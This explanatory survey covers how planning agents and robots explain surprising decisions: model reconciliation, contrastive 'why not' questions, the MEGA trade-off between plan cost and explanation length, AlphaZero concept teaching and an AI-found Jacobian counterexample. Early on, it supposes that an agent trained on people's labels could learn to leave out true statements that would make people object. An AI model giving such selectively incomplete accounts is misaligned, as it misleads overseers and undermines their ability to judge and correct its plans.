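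An explanation that covers every possibility often tells people things they already know. In the example, the robot tells the supervisor that it needs a working hand to clear rubble, which she knew. The robot can avoid this by first asking what she knows. If she confirms that she knows about a collapsed path, the robot may find that its plan is optimal in every remaining model, so it has nothing to explain.

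If the agent has no estimate of $M_h$, it can learn from people's labels, much as Zhang and colleagues' planner did, except that people see true statements about the agent's model before they label the steps. The agent then picks the set of statements that takes the least effort to communicate and should make every step acceptable. This comes close to training the agent to satisfy its listeners. It can't lie outright, because it can choose only true statements, but it could still learn to leave out the ones that would lead people to object.

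Even perfect knowledge of $M_h$ would not guarantee a useful explanation. In a large building, someone might accept every correction to the map and still not see why the robot's route is best. For some problems, no general method can establish that a plan is optimal. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that optimal planning is undecidable for hybrid systems, which combine discrete actions with continuous change, and questions whether explanations need optimal plans.

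### Answering "why not that?"

People who question a plan often have a particular alternative in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans from three settings and collected 168 questions, 157 of them "why" questions. About 90% of the 168 contrasted a specific choice in the plan with an alternative. In 75 questions, the most common kind, people asked why the plan included a certain action at all. In another 35, they asked why it used one action instead of another.

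These participants already knew how the planning problems worked. In an automated drilling project that Krarup and colleagues describe, users at first asked mainly about the system's model as a whole, then turned to individual decisions once they understood and trusted it. The 90% figure is therefore probably too high for people new to a system.

Krarup and colleagues' method turns each question into a constraint. Suppose the supervisor asks why the search robot isn't using the passage with the rubble. The system adds a rule that the route must go through that passage, runs the planner again and shows the new plan next to the original. The supervisor can see that the rubble route is possible but worse than the original, and can then add another condition or stop. If the original plan wasn't optimal, the supervisor's suggestion may be better.

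The agent doesn't need $M_h$ for this, because the person's question shows what they expected. But both plans come from the agent's model, so a supervisor who thinks the robot's map is wrong learns only that the robot's plan is better according to that map. Krarup and colleagues accept that some users will still be convinced at the end that their own plan is best.

Model reconciliation can make use of such questions too. If the person has named a set of alternatives $\Pi_f$, the corrections only have to satisfy

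$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}_h) \leq C(\pi', \widehat{M}_h) \quad \text{for every } \pi' \in \Pi_f$$

Showing that the plan beats the person's alternative never takes more corrections than showing that it beats every possible alternative, and it may take far fewer. Sreedharan and colleagues also suggest a version for listeners who can't handle the full model. The agent explains the task in a simplified form and adds only the details that rule out the person's alternative.

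### When there is no shared vocabulary

Krarup and colleagues' method still requires the person and the planner to use the same names for actions, objects and facts. Many systems have no such names. A program that plays a video game may represent each moment as an image or as the contents of the console's memory. A player would not understand a list of corrections in those terms.

In *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020), the person supplies the vocabulary for explanations. The paper's example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a character has to jump over a skull to reach a key. The person lists concepts that seem relevant, such as "on a ladder" or "no skull on the left", and the system trains a classifier to recognise each one from examples. It can then describe any moment in the game using those concepts.

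If the person asks why the character doesn't walk left instead of jumping, the system can simulate the move and detect that it fails, but it still has to identify the cause. It starts with the concepts that were absent when the move failed, then samples similar moments when the character can walk left. If a concept is absent in any of those, walking left can't depend on it, so the system rules it out. In this case "no skull on the left" remains, and the system gives it as the missing requirement. A similar method handles alternatives that work but have too high a cost. In a version of the game where the character can attack the skull, the system explains that attacking has a cost of at least 500, compared with 20 for the whole original plan.

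The classifiers make mistakes, and a concept may remain only because the system took too few samples to rule it out. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore have the system calculate how likely each explanation is to be correct and withhold those below a set level of confidence. If no concept remains, the person's list is incomplete. The system can then show the person one moment when the move works and one when it fails, and ask what is different. This helps only if the person knows the missing concept. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues write that they know of no general method for teaching people new concepts.

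These explanations show why the alternative is worse, but not how the program chose. A program that jumped whenever it could would get the same explanation as one that jumped only because of the skull.

### Explaining with language models

Language models can often match a person's words to an agent's internal terms without training a classifier for every concept. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) use one in a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. If the user asks why the robot can't pick up the "greenish cup", the language model looks for a matching object and action in the robot's records. The robot may not know that kind of object, may not currently see it, or may never have learned the action. It may also believe that a condition for the action isn't met,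 or it may be able to pick up the cup after all. The system reports whichever it finds, so it doesn't need a full model of the user's beliefs.

The user can also correct the robot. If it won't open a drawer because its record lists the drawer as already open, the user can say that the drawer is closed, and the system updates the record.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded or staged situations, running each three times. It was right 100% of the time when the robot hadn't detected an object and 78.8% of the time when a condition wasn't met. Many of the errors came from obscure names. For example, the robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet by its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an Ikea bag. Adding a small dictionary of such terms raised accuracy from 78.8% to 92.4%. These figures average the judgements of one of the researchers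 and of the language model that produced the answers. The two agreed closely, but neither is independent, and the researchers haven't yet run a user study.

Besch and colleagues compared their system with a simpler one, in which the same language model received the camera images and the user's questions but not the robot's records. The simpler system did considerably worse on every test because it had to guess from the images what the robot believed, so its explanations could be unfaithful. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) also ties the language model to a separate source of facts. Language models translate the user's question into a formal query, a planning system works out the explanation, and the models put it into ordinary conversation.

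In most earlier work on model reconciliation, the agent's model is the standard and the person's model changes to fit it. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a dialogue in which the person and the robot each supply facts that the other lacks. The proposal covers only cases where both models are incomplete but contain nothing false. When the models contradict each other, someone has to decide which is right. Besch and colleagues let the user overrule the robot, which makes sense when the user can see the drawer. But the search robot's supervisor can't see the building, so a robot that accepted the supervisor's corrections would replace its accurate map with the old one.

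## Why the best decision and the expected decision differ

The search robot surprises its supervisor because the supervisor has an old map. The example is one case of a more general argument:

1. The agent chooses a plan that is optimal in its own model, $M$.
2. The person expects a plan that looks best in $M_h$, as far as they can work that out.
3. The two models differ, or the agent can calculate further than the person, and this changes which plans come out best.
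4. So the agent chooses a plan the person does not expect.

Any of the premises can fail. A planner that is short of time may return a plan that is good but not the best, and people often expect whatever the agent did last time without comparing the alternatives. The third premise needs the most care, because two models can differ in many ways without affecting the choice. If the old map leaves out a wall on the top floor and the robot only has to cross the ground floor, the supervisor and the robot will still agree on the route.

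Suppose the robot's best route takes 10 minutes and the next best takes 14. If the supervisor's estimate for each route is wrong by less than 2 minutes, they will still prefer the faster one. In general, if the supervisor's estimate for every plan is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and the best plan beats the runner-up by more than $2\varepsilon$, the supervisor and the robot will pick the same plan.

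When the gap is smaller, they may pick different plans, but the expected plan $\pi_h$ can't be much worse than the optimal plan $\pi^*$:

$$C(\pi_h, M) \leq C(\pi_h, M_h) + \varepsilon \leq C(\pi^*, M_h) + \varepsilon \leq C(\pi^*, M) + 2\varepsilon$$

The middle step holds because $\pi_h$ is the best plan in the person's model. If people are only slightly wrong about costs, an agent can do what they expect with a plan that costs little more than the best one. The guarantee fails if the person thinks a possible plan is impossible, as the supervisor does about the new opening, because the error is then infinite. It also fails if the person can't find the best plan in their own model.

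### When meeting expectations is free

Several plans may tie for best. Write $\text{Opt}(M)$ for the set of plans that are optimal in the agent's model, and $\Pi_h$ again for the plans the person expects. An agent that insists on an optimal plan has to surprise the person only if

$$\text{Opt}(M) \cap \Pi_h = \emptyset$$

If some of the best plans are also plans people expect, the agent can choose one of those without giving anything up, as in six of Kulkarni and colleagues' driving problems. A very small weight on expectations is enough to make the agent choose an expected plan over equally good ones.

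Two moves can also be equally good in chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, observe that its training doesn't reward quick wins. In a winning position, grandmasters often simplify to finish the game safely, whereas AlphaZero sometimes chooses a slow strategic win. If both moves are certain to win, a rule that favours the simpler one would make the program less confusing to onlookers without losing it any games.

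A tie also affects how an agent's choice can be truthfully explained. When AlphaZero chooses between two lines of play of nearly equal value, Schut and colleagues treat the choice as arbitrary and leave it out of their search for the program's reasons. An accurate explanation of such a choice is that the other line was about as good.

### Four sources of difference

When the agent can't meet expectations without making a worse decision, the right remedy depends on why the expected decision differs from the best one. *Explicability* lists several things an observer may get wrong about an agent, including its beliefs, goals, capabilities and rewards, and adds the observer's computing power as another cause. These causes fall into four groups: facts, goals and rewards, abilities, and computing power.

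A difference over facts is usually the easiest to resolve. The robot can tell the supervisor that the corridor is blocked, which is enough if the supervisor trusts its sensors.

Differences over goals and costs need more care because the agent may be the one that is wrong. The robot that breaks light bulbs to darken a room could explain that it assigns no cost to breaking them. The owner would then understand the choice, but would want to change the robot's costs rather than their own model. The explanation is useful mainly because it reveals this disagreement.

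People often misjudge a robot's abilities because they can't see them. Onlookers couldn't tell that some of the blocks in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were heavy, and someone watching a robot with a protruding arm may not realise that it needs more room. A short statement can correct such a mistake, but a demonstration may work better, and people who work with the robot every day will probably learn its limits anyway.

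Power of calculation is different because a person may be right about every fact, goal and ability and still be unable to work out which plan is best. The survey found surprisingly little research on this, although models trained on people's labels probably reflect some human limits without representing them separately. The survey suggests modelling people as looking only a certain number of steps ahead. An agent with such a model could predict, for example, that a plan whose benefit arrives at step nine will puzzle someone who looks only four steps ahead.

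In such a case, the person already has the relevant facts. The agent can show what follows from each option, teach the person what to look for, or choose something easier for them to follow. Sometimes it can also offer a proof they can check.

### Chess, where there is nothing to correct

In chess, both players see the whole board, know the rules and want to win, so they differ mainly in how well they calculate. But *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) says that the style of modern chess programs, or engines, is often alien to even the best human players. Commentators regularly point out "engine moves" that only a computer would play. People who copy an engine's move often can't follow it up.

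Model reconciliation can't help these players. If $M$ and $M_h$ are the same, the engine's best move is already optimal in the person's model, so an explanation with no corrections counts as complete even though the person may still not understand why the move is good.

Some moves may have no short explanation. A proof that a move wins has to cover every reply the opponent could make, then every reply to the engine's next move, and so on. If the opponent has 30 legal moves each time, a proof five replies deep may have to include $30^5$ lines of play, or about 24 million. Hamade and colleagues note a theoretical reason to doubt that a shorter proof always exists. Evaluating game trees in general is believed to lie outside NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly.

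Many good chess moves have short explanations. A checkmate in two moves is easy to demonstrate, and people also accept reasons that fall well short of proof, such as "this knight has no good squares". A move is hard to explain when it is good because of many small consequences that don't fit any principle the person knows.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In the published version of their study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues tested whether people can learn ideas from AlphaZero that human games do not contain. They looked for these ideas in the program's neural network, by comparing lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it considered and rejected. A "concept" was a vector $v$ that satisfied

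$$v^\top z_t^+ \geq v^\top z_t^-$$

at each step $t$, where $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the network's internal activations in the preferred and rejected lines. (The inequality is reversed for ideas about what to avoid.) Among the vectors that met the condition, the researchers took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which keeps most of the entries at zero.

The researchers first tried to teach each resulting concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not seem to have learned it, and this eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not account for those concepts better than human games did.

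Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. They first solved a set of chess puzzles, each illustrating one of the concepts. Next they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, without any label or description of the concept. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

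All four improved, from 0 to 5 out of 12, 4 to 7 out of 12, 3 to 5 out of 12, and 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved a quarter of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's play and just under half afterwards. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move left a weakness near the opponent's king, so the detour helped White even though it looks like a wasted move. Several moves later, White can sacrifice the queen and come out ahead, but the same sacrifice loses without that weakness. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" after seeing the calculations, so a few lines of play were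 enough to make sense of it.

The study was small and had no comparison group that practised on other difficult puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from learning to look for strange moves in general, although they think this is less likely with such experienced players. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance. But the scoring may have missed some learning, because the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

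A player can also choose the same move as AlphaZero without understanding the idea behind it. One grandmaster found the right pawn move in the first round but missed AlphaZero's follow-up, and later failed a puzzle about the same idea.

Schut and colleagues suggest several reasons why AlphaZero plays differently from people. Players learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, that draw their attention to some moves and away from others. AlphaZero puts less weight on material and more on space and active pieces. It can also examine far more positions.

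They also suggest that AlphaZero and human players have slightly different aims. AlphaZero searches for the best move against an opponent who plays perfectly, while a person in a drawn position may choose a slightly worse move that complicates the game, hoping that a human opponent will go wrong. These suggestions are conjectures, but the last one means that even in chess, part of what looks like a gap in calculation may be a difference in goals.

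McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations, although AlphaZero was trained without any human games. This overlap may be part of why a few examples could teach grandmasters something new.

Go players have had a similar experience since 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. In Michelle Kim's article *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, a leading player says that learning from AI depends less on reasoning through each move than on developing "a gut feeling". Top players still don't understand all of the programs' moves, and Lee objects that copying moves from an answer key is no longer art. These are the impressions of a few professionals,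 but they suggest that people can learn to expect a move, which makes it explicable in the planning sense, even when nobody has explained it and they can't say why it is good.

### Moves that a weaker partner can continue

An engine can also adapt to people's limits, for example by playing as they do. The Maia engines learned from tens of millions of human games to predict the move a player at a given level would make, and they don't search ahead. A Maia engine is about as close as chess comes to a purely explicable agent, which limits its strength. In Hamade and colleagues' tests, the version trained on players at roughly the 20th percentile of an online chess site scored 0% against Leela, a far stronger engine modelled on AlphaZero.

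Hamade and colleagues wanted chess engines that stay strong but leave positions a weaker player can handle. They set up a form of tag-team chess in which each side has a strong engine and a weak one. Before every move, a coin toss decides which engine plays, and the two can't communicate. A brilliant move by the strong engine can therefore hurt its side if the weak engine has to play next and can't find the right follow-up.

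The weak partner on both teams was the Maia engine just described. Leela was the strong player on one team, and three new engines took turns in that role on the other. The most successful, which the researchers call Expector, considers the four possible results of the next two coin tosses and picks the move with the best average chance of winning:

$$m^* = \arg\max_m \; \frac{1}{4} \sum_{s \in \{00,\,01,\,10,\,11\}} w(m, s)$$

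Here $w(m, s)$ is the chance of winning after move $m$ if the tosses come out as $s$. Tree searches ahead using only Maia's predictions and evaluations, and Attuned is a version of Leela trained further on tag-team games.

| Engine | Score against Leela's team in tag-team chess | Score against Leela alone in ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 12.5% |

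A draw counts as half a win, so 50% would mean the teams were equally good. All three engines beat Leela's team even though they are much weaker players. A team with Maia in both roles scored only 7.5%, so weakness alone doesn't explain this result.

Expector's own moves gave away an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances per move, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But Expector's weak partner gave away 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner gave away 4.21. Expector's small sacrifice was worth it because its partner made fewer or less serious mistakes.

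Expector's score of 66.5% came partly from helping its partner and partly from setting traps for the weak player on the other team. A version that only set traps scored 62.5%, and one that only helped its partner scored 57.0%. Considerate play did help by itself, but the 66.5% overstates its value for most real collaborations, which have no weak opponent to trick.

The engines also depended on a fairly accurate model of their partner. With partners that imitated 23 individual players, Expector used the general Maia model closest to each player's rating and won clearly in 18 cases, though its median score was only 53.3%. It scored 44% and lost when its partner was a weakened version of the Stockfish engine, which plays about as well as the weak Maia but in a very different style. The engines therefore needed some information about how a partner chooses moves, as well as how strong the partner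 is.

Every partner in these experiments was a program, so the results don't show that people would benefit. But strong human players do something similar. In a chess variant called "hand and brain", one player names a type of piece and the other decides how to move it. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that he often passes over the objectively best piece for one that suits a weaker partner.

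Hamade and colleagues call a move interpretable if a weaker player can find a good way to continue after it. This differs from explicability, since a surprising exchange of queens may lead to an easily won position, while a natural-looking attack may require ten precise moves. The difference matters when a person may have to take over, and the researchers compare tag-team chess to a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver. Sreedharan and colleagues write that early versions of Tesla's Autopilot seemed to assume that drivers could return to full alertness whenever the system ran into trouble. Those drivers would not have been helped by the car driving as they expected up to that moment.

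### Checking, following and finding in mathematics

A chess player usually needs another engine to confirm that an engine's move is best, but in mathematics, a result that nobody could have predicted may be easy to check. For example, in July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample using the company's model Fable 5, as Monash Lens reports in *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*.

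The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of complex numbers into another using polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication. Some of these maps never send two nearby points to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are. The counterexample takes three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and returns three. With $u = 1 + xy$ as shorthand, they are:

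$$\begin{aligned}
F_1 &= u^3 z + u(1+3u)\,y^2 \\
F_2 &= y + 3xu^2 z + 3x(1+3u)\,y^2 \\
F_3 &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z
\end{aligned}$$

A reader can check by hand that $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ all go to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. For the second point, for example, $F_3 = 2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$. The Jacobian determinant is $-2$ everywhere, and because it is a nonzero constant, nearby points stay apart. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the example with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

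None of this shows why the example works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog *What's new*, the mathematician Terence Tao writes that in this form it looks like "a massive miracle". The determinant of a typical map of this kind is a polynomial with about 1,300 terms besides the constant. Here all of those terms cancel, although each of the map's three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that a brute-force search would be unlikely to find such a map.

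Mathematicians soon worked out a more intelligible route to the example, and Tao's post, dated a day after the announcement, sets it out. It starts from the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, $L_1L_2L_3$, and any of the three could have been the linear polynomial at the start:

$$L_1 \cdot (L_2L_3) = L_2 \cdot (L_1L_3) = L_3 \cdot (L_1L_2)$$

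Three different starting pairs therefore give the same product, so three points collide. Nearby pairs don't collide if the linear polynomial's root is kept apart from the quadratic's roots, because a small change can't turn one into the other. A further condition fixes how the two polynomials are scaled. This already gives a map that keeps nearby points apart but still sends some distant ones to the same place.

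The remaining task is to fit the construction into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao restricts it to a suitable slice and shows by calculation that polynomials can convert the slice into that space. But he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why this works.

In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen also tried to make sense of the example. They used a few simple properties to derive which combinations of variables appear in the formulas, but they did not derive the coefficients.

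Checking the counterexample, understanding it and finding it take different levels of skill. Someone with a little algebra can check it. Following Tao's account takes more training, and even then the reader has to accept one step because a calculation supports it. Finding the counterexample is harder still, and the explanation came only after people knew the counterexample. A person who could not have found a decision may therefore still be able to check it, and may later understand most of it.

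In September 2026, a public dispute began over how much that understanding matters. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a statement that Tao published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI will produce true-or-false answers faster than mathematicians can do this work, leaving the ideas undeveloped.

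Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts. He agrees that understanding gives mathematics its value, but notes that standards of understanding have changed before. For example, the classification of finite simple groups rests on thousands of pages written over decades, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects that groups of mathematicians will interpret what AI systems produce, much as they already do with one another's work.

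Nguyen's example shows that mathematics can work even when no one person understands everything. But people worked out each part of that proof, so the understanding existed, though it was spread among them. With an AI result, someone may still have to develop that understanding, as Tao and others did for the Jacobian counterexample. The counterexample was short and famous, and experts were eager to study it. A long proof of an obscure theorem may never get the same attention.

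Whether this matters depends on what people want from the result. Someone who only needs to know whether the conjecture holds in three dimensions can stop after checking the counterexample. But a mathematician working on the two-dimensional case, which was still open when Tao wrote, would want to know why the construction works in three dimensions and whether something similar could work in two.

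## Weighing a worse decision against a longer explanation

When an agent's best plan would surprise people, the agent can also choose a plan between the best one and the expected one. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot that can perform new manoeuvres after a recent software update. Using all of them at once might alarm the person working with it. The robot could instead explain and use a few of them, and do the rest of the job the old, slower way until the person has learned what it can now do.

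A planner called MEGA (Multi-model Explanation Generation Algorithm) finds such compromises by choosing the plan and the explanation together. Earlier planners either looked for an expected plan or chose the best plan and then worked out how to explain it.

### How MEGA chooses

MEGA considers pairs made up of a plan $\pi$ and a set of corrections $\mathcal{E}$ to the person's model. The plan has to work in the agent's model, and it has to be optimal in the person's model once the person has heard the corrections. Among the pairs that meet both conditions, MEGA picks the one that minimises

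$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha \times \left( C(\pi, M) - C^*_M \right)$$

Here $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of corrections, and the bracket is the extra cost of the plan compared with the agent's best. The designer sets the weight $\alpha$, which works like an exchange rate. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent will accept up to two extra units of cost to save one correction. (In Zhang and colleagues' formula, a larger $\alpha$ kept the agent closer to people's expectations. Here it keeps the agent closer to its own best plan.)

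At $\alpha = 0$, MEGA ignores the plan's cost and picks whichever plan needs the fewest corrections. Chakraborti and colleagues call this the most explicable plan, but it may still need some explanation, because the plan the person expects may be impossible. Planners that only maximise an explicability score would choose the closest plan to the expected one that they could carry out, without explaining the difference, whereas MEGA also supplies the missing corrections.

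If $\alpha$ is large enough, MEGA picks whichever of the agent's optimal plans needs the shortest explanation, whereas ordinary model reconciliation explains the plan the agent has already chosen. Setting $\alpha$ to the total number of differences between the two models is enough if every worse plan costs at least one unit more than the best. No explanation can contain more corrections than there are differences, so a shorter explanation can't make up for the extra cost.

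To explain the rubble route, the search robot has to make one correction, telling the supervisor that the expected corridor is blocked. To explain the shorter route, it has to make three, because it must also say that two stretches the supervisor thinks are closed are now open. If the rubble route costs $d$ units more than the shorter one, the rubble route scores $1 + \alpha d$ and the shorter route scores $3$, so the robot switches to the shorter route when $\alpha$ exceeds $2/d$. If clearing the rubble makes $d = 10$, for example, the threshold is $\alpha = 0.2$.

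MEGA finds the candidates with much the same search as for a minimally complete explanation, trying small sets of corrections before larger ones. In each corrected model, it looks for optimal plans that the agent can carry out. It stops at the first model in which one of the agent's own optimal plans is also optimal. Every untried model needs at least as many corrections, and no plan's extra cost can be negative, so no later candidate could score better.

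MEGA uses $\alpha$ only to rank the candidates after the search. If the robot's radio link gets worse and messages become harder to send, the robot can lower $\alpha$ and choose again from the same list.

The search is slow, however, because every corrected model is a new planning problem. Chakraborti and colleagues timed it on two sets of problems. In one, an observer has outdated ideas about what a Mars rover must do before taking a picture. Meeting the observer's expectations can take six actions instead of one, and correcting them can take up to six statements. In the other, onlookers think a robot barman needs two hands for what it can do with one.

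| Differences between the models | Rover, three problems | Barman, three problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 8 seconds | 2 to 45 seconds |
| 7 | 6 seconds to 2 minutes | 1 to 70 minutes |
| 10 | 1 to 18 minutes | 16 to 93 minutes |

These times are for a faster version of MEGA that checks only one optimal plan in each model. It can miss a good compromise, and Sreedharan and colleagues note in their book that its explanations may be longer than necessary. The robot works out the explanation before setting off, so the person who asks for it doesn't have to wait, but a robot in a damaged building can't spend an hour and a half choosing a route.

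### Working out the exchange rate

Chakraborti and colleagues also report average costs and explanation lengths for three kinds of plan in a simulated search of a building. A *balanced* plan is a compromise between the agent's optimal plan and the one that is optimal on the person's map. The last column gives each plan's score in MEGA's formula, taking 5.5 as the lowest possible cost:

| Plan | Average cost | Average number of corrections | Score |
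|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 5.5 | 2.5 | $2.5$ |
| Balanced | 8.5 | 1 | $1 + 3\alpha$ |
| Explicable | 16 | 0 | $10.5\alpha$ |

The best plan is the one with the lowest score. That is the explicable plan when $10.5\alpha < 1 + 3\alpha$, or when $\alpha$ is below about 0.13. The balanced plan then has the lowest score until $\alpha = 0.5$, where its score of $1 + 3\alpha$ reaches the optimal plan's 2.5. Above that, the optimal plan has the lowest score.

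A compromise can work here because the first correction saves more than the later ones. Moving from the explicable plan to the balanced one takes one correction and saves 7.5 units of cost. Moving from there to the optimal plan takes another 1.5 corrections and saves only 3 units, or 2 per correction. If the later corrections each saved more than the first, the balanced plan would not have the lowest score at any value of $\alpha$.

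The calculation is only an illustration, because the averages come from different sets of maps and the building may contain no task with exactly these options. But it does show how much pure conformity can raise a plan's cost, which was almost three times as high for the explicable plans as for the optimal ones.

### Do people ask for fewer explanations?

These figures come from the game in which 27 people played the robot's supervisor on 12 maps each. On six maps, players saw the robot's optimal plan. On the other six, they might instead see an explicable plan, which was optimal on the player's own map, or a balanced one. Only three maps had both an explicable and a balanced plan, and the published comparison uses two of them. Those two maps produced 54 responses, of which 13 were to explicable plans and 12 to balanced ones.

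Players asked for an explanation roughly four times out of 13 when the plan was explicable. They asked far more often when it was balanced or optimal, and about equally often for each. When a plan looked suboptimal on their map, they went without an explanation only 20 to 25% of the time.

Chakraborti and colleagues expected this, because a balanced plan also looks suboptimal until the robot has explained it. But the result weakens the case for balanced plans, since they shorten the explanation without reducing how often the person has to stop and ask for one. MEGA's formula doesn't include a penalty for those interruptions.

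Suppose that having to give any explanation at all is as bad as $f$ extra corrections. The scores become $2.5 + f$ for the optimal plan, $1 + f + 3\alpha$ for the balanced plan and $10.5\alpha$ for the explicable one. The explicable plan now has the lowest score until $\alpha$ reaches $(1 + f)/7.5$. When $f$ is 2.75, that limit is 0.5, and the balanced plan is no longer the best choice for any $\alpha$. So if having to explain is as bad as about three corrections, the robot should either do what the supervisor expects or take its best route and explain it in full.

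The scoring offers a fairly simple reason why players requested explanations of explicable plans. A wrong answer left them 70 points worse off than a right one, while they lost only 5 points for requesting an explanation. If the explanation settles the question, it is worth requesting whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in 14. The researchers also told players that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, although no such route appeared in the game. Anyone who took the warning seriously should have asked even when they were 98% sure that a route was possible. A real supervisor with other work to do would probably ask less often.

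Chakraborti and colleagues give a second reason, which would also apply outside the game. People can't always tell that a plan is optimal, even on their own map, so an agent can do exactly what the person's model implies and still face questions.

The players also seemed to fall into two groups, one of which asked about surprising plans much more often. A single value of $\alpha$ would suit neither group well, so the researchers suggest that an agent learn the right value for each person. Requests alone would be ambiguous, because someone who stops asking may trust the robot or may find its explanations too much trouble. The first person would be happy with the optimal plan, while the second might prefer a plan that needs no explanation.

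### What the formula leaves out

MEGA adds a count of corrections to an amount of time, energy or risk, although the two have no common unit. The designer has to convert between them by choosing $\alpha$, and the right value changes if someone measures routes in seconds instead of minutes. Weights like this are common in engineering, but the formula doesn't determine what they should be. For a rescue robot, someone has to decide how many minutes of the robot's time one sentence to the supervisor is worth.

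The number of corrections is also a crude measure of what an explanation costs or achieves. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, measure how much a message tells the listener. If $P_h(\pi)$ is the probability the listener gives to the robot's actual plan, the gain from a message $o$ is

$$\log \frac{P_h(\pi \mid o)}{P_h(\pi)}$$

Suppose the listener thinks four plans are equally likely. A message that fits only the right plan gives the listener 2 bits of information, and one that fits all four gives none. In Persiani and Hellström's warehouse example, a robot that describes its plan in order first says that it will go to the central corridor. With the new method, it first mentions the red circle it will pick up, which reveals much more about its goal. They found that listeners could identify the goal much sooner this way than when the robot listed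 its actions in order or in reverse.

Their measure also rules out lying about the plan, because a message that names an action the robot won't take has a gain of minus infinity. But it covers only what the robot will do, and a supervisor may know the exact route and still not see why it is best. The measure therefore can't simply replace the number of corrections in MEGA's formula.

The trade-off also doesn't fully account for the person's own effort. In the first version of their paper, Chakraborti and colleagues say that it ignores the mental burden on the person. In the published version, they use the length of the explanation as a proxy for both the burden of communication on the robot and the listener's effort. But length doesn't capture the work of checking a plan. Telling someone that one corridor is blocked takes a few words, but they may then have to compare a dozen remaining routes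 to see that the robot's is the best.

MEGA assumes that people can work out perfectly whether a plan is optimal. It therefore treats a plan as fully explained once it is optimal in the person's corrected model, even if the person can't see that it is. It also requires knowledge of the person's model, which Besch and colleagues call unrealistic in assistive robotics because users would find it cumbersome to spell out everything they believe.

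MEGA also treats every correction only as a penalty, although the new opening may matter to whoever enters the building next. At low values of $\alpha$, MEGA leaves the opening out because that makes the explanation shorter. A better formula would subtract each correction's value to the listener from its penalty, so some corrections would be worth making even when the robot's plan didn't require them.

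In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues set out a more flexible formula:

$$\alpha \, C(\pi) + \beta \, C(\mathcal{E}) + \gamma \, C_{IE}(\pi, M_h + \mathcal{E})$$

The first term is the cost of the plan. The second is the effort of communicating the explanation, ideally including how hard it is for the listener to understand. The third is a penalty for any surprise that remains. MEGA allows no remaining surprise, since its plans must be optimal in the corrected model. With the third term, an agent can leave a small oddity unexplained if explaining it would take more effort than it is worth. But the designer must now choose three weights, and the formula still has no term for the value of an accurate map.

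### Actions that inform the observer

An agent can also explain itself through its actions. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) treats explanations as actions within the plan, each with its own cost. The planner tracks both the real situation and what the observer believes about it. The agent can take a step only if it is possible and the observer believes it is. A message can change that belief, but so can an ordinary action that the observer sees. The paper calls the resulting plans *self-explaining plans*.

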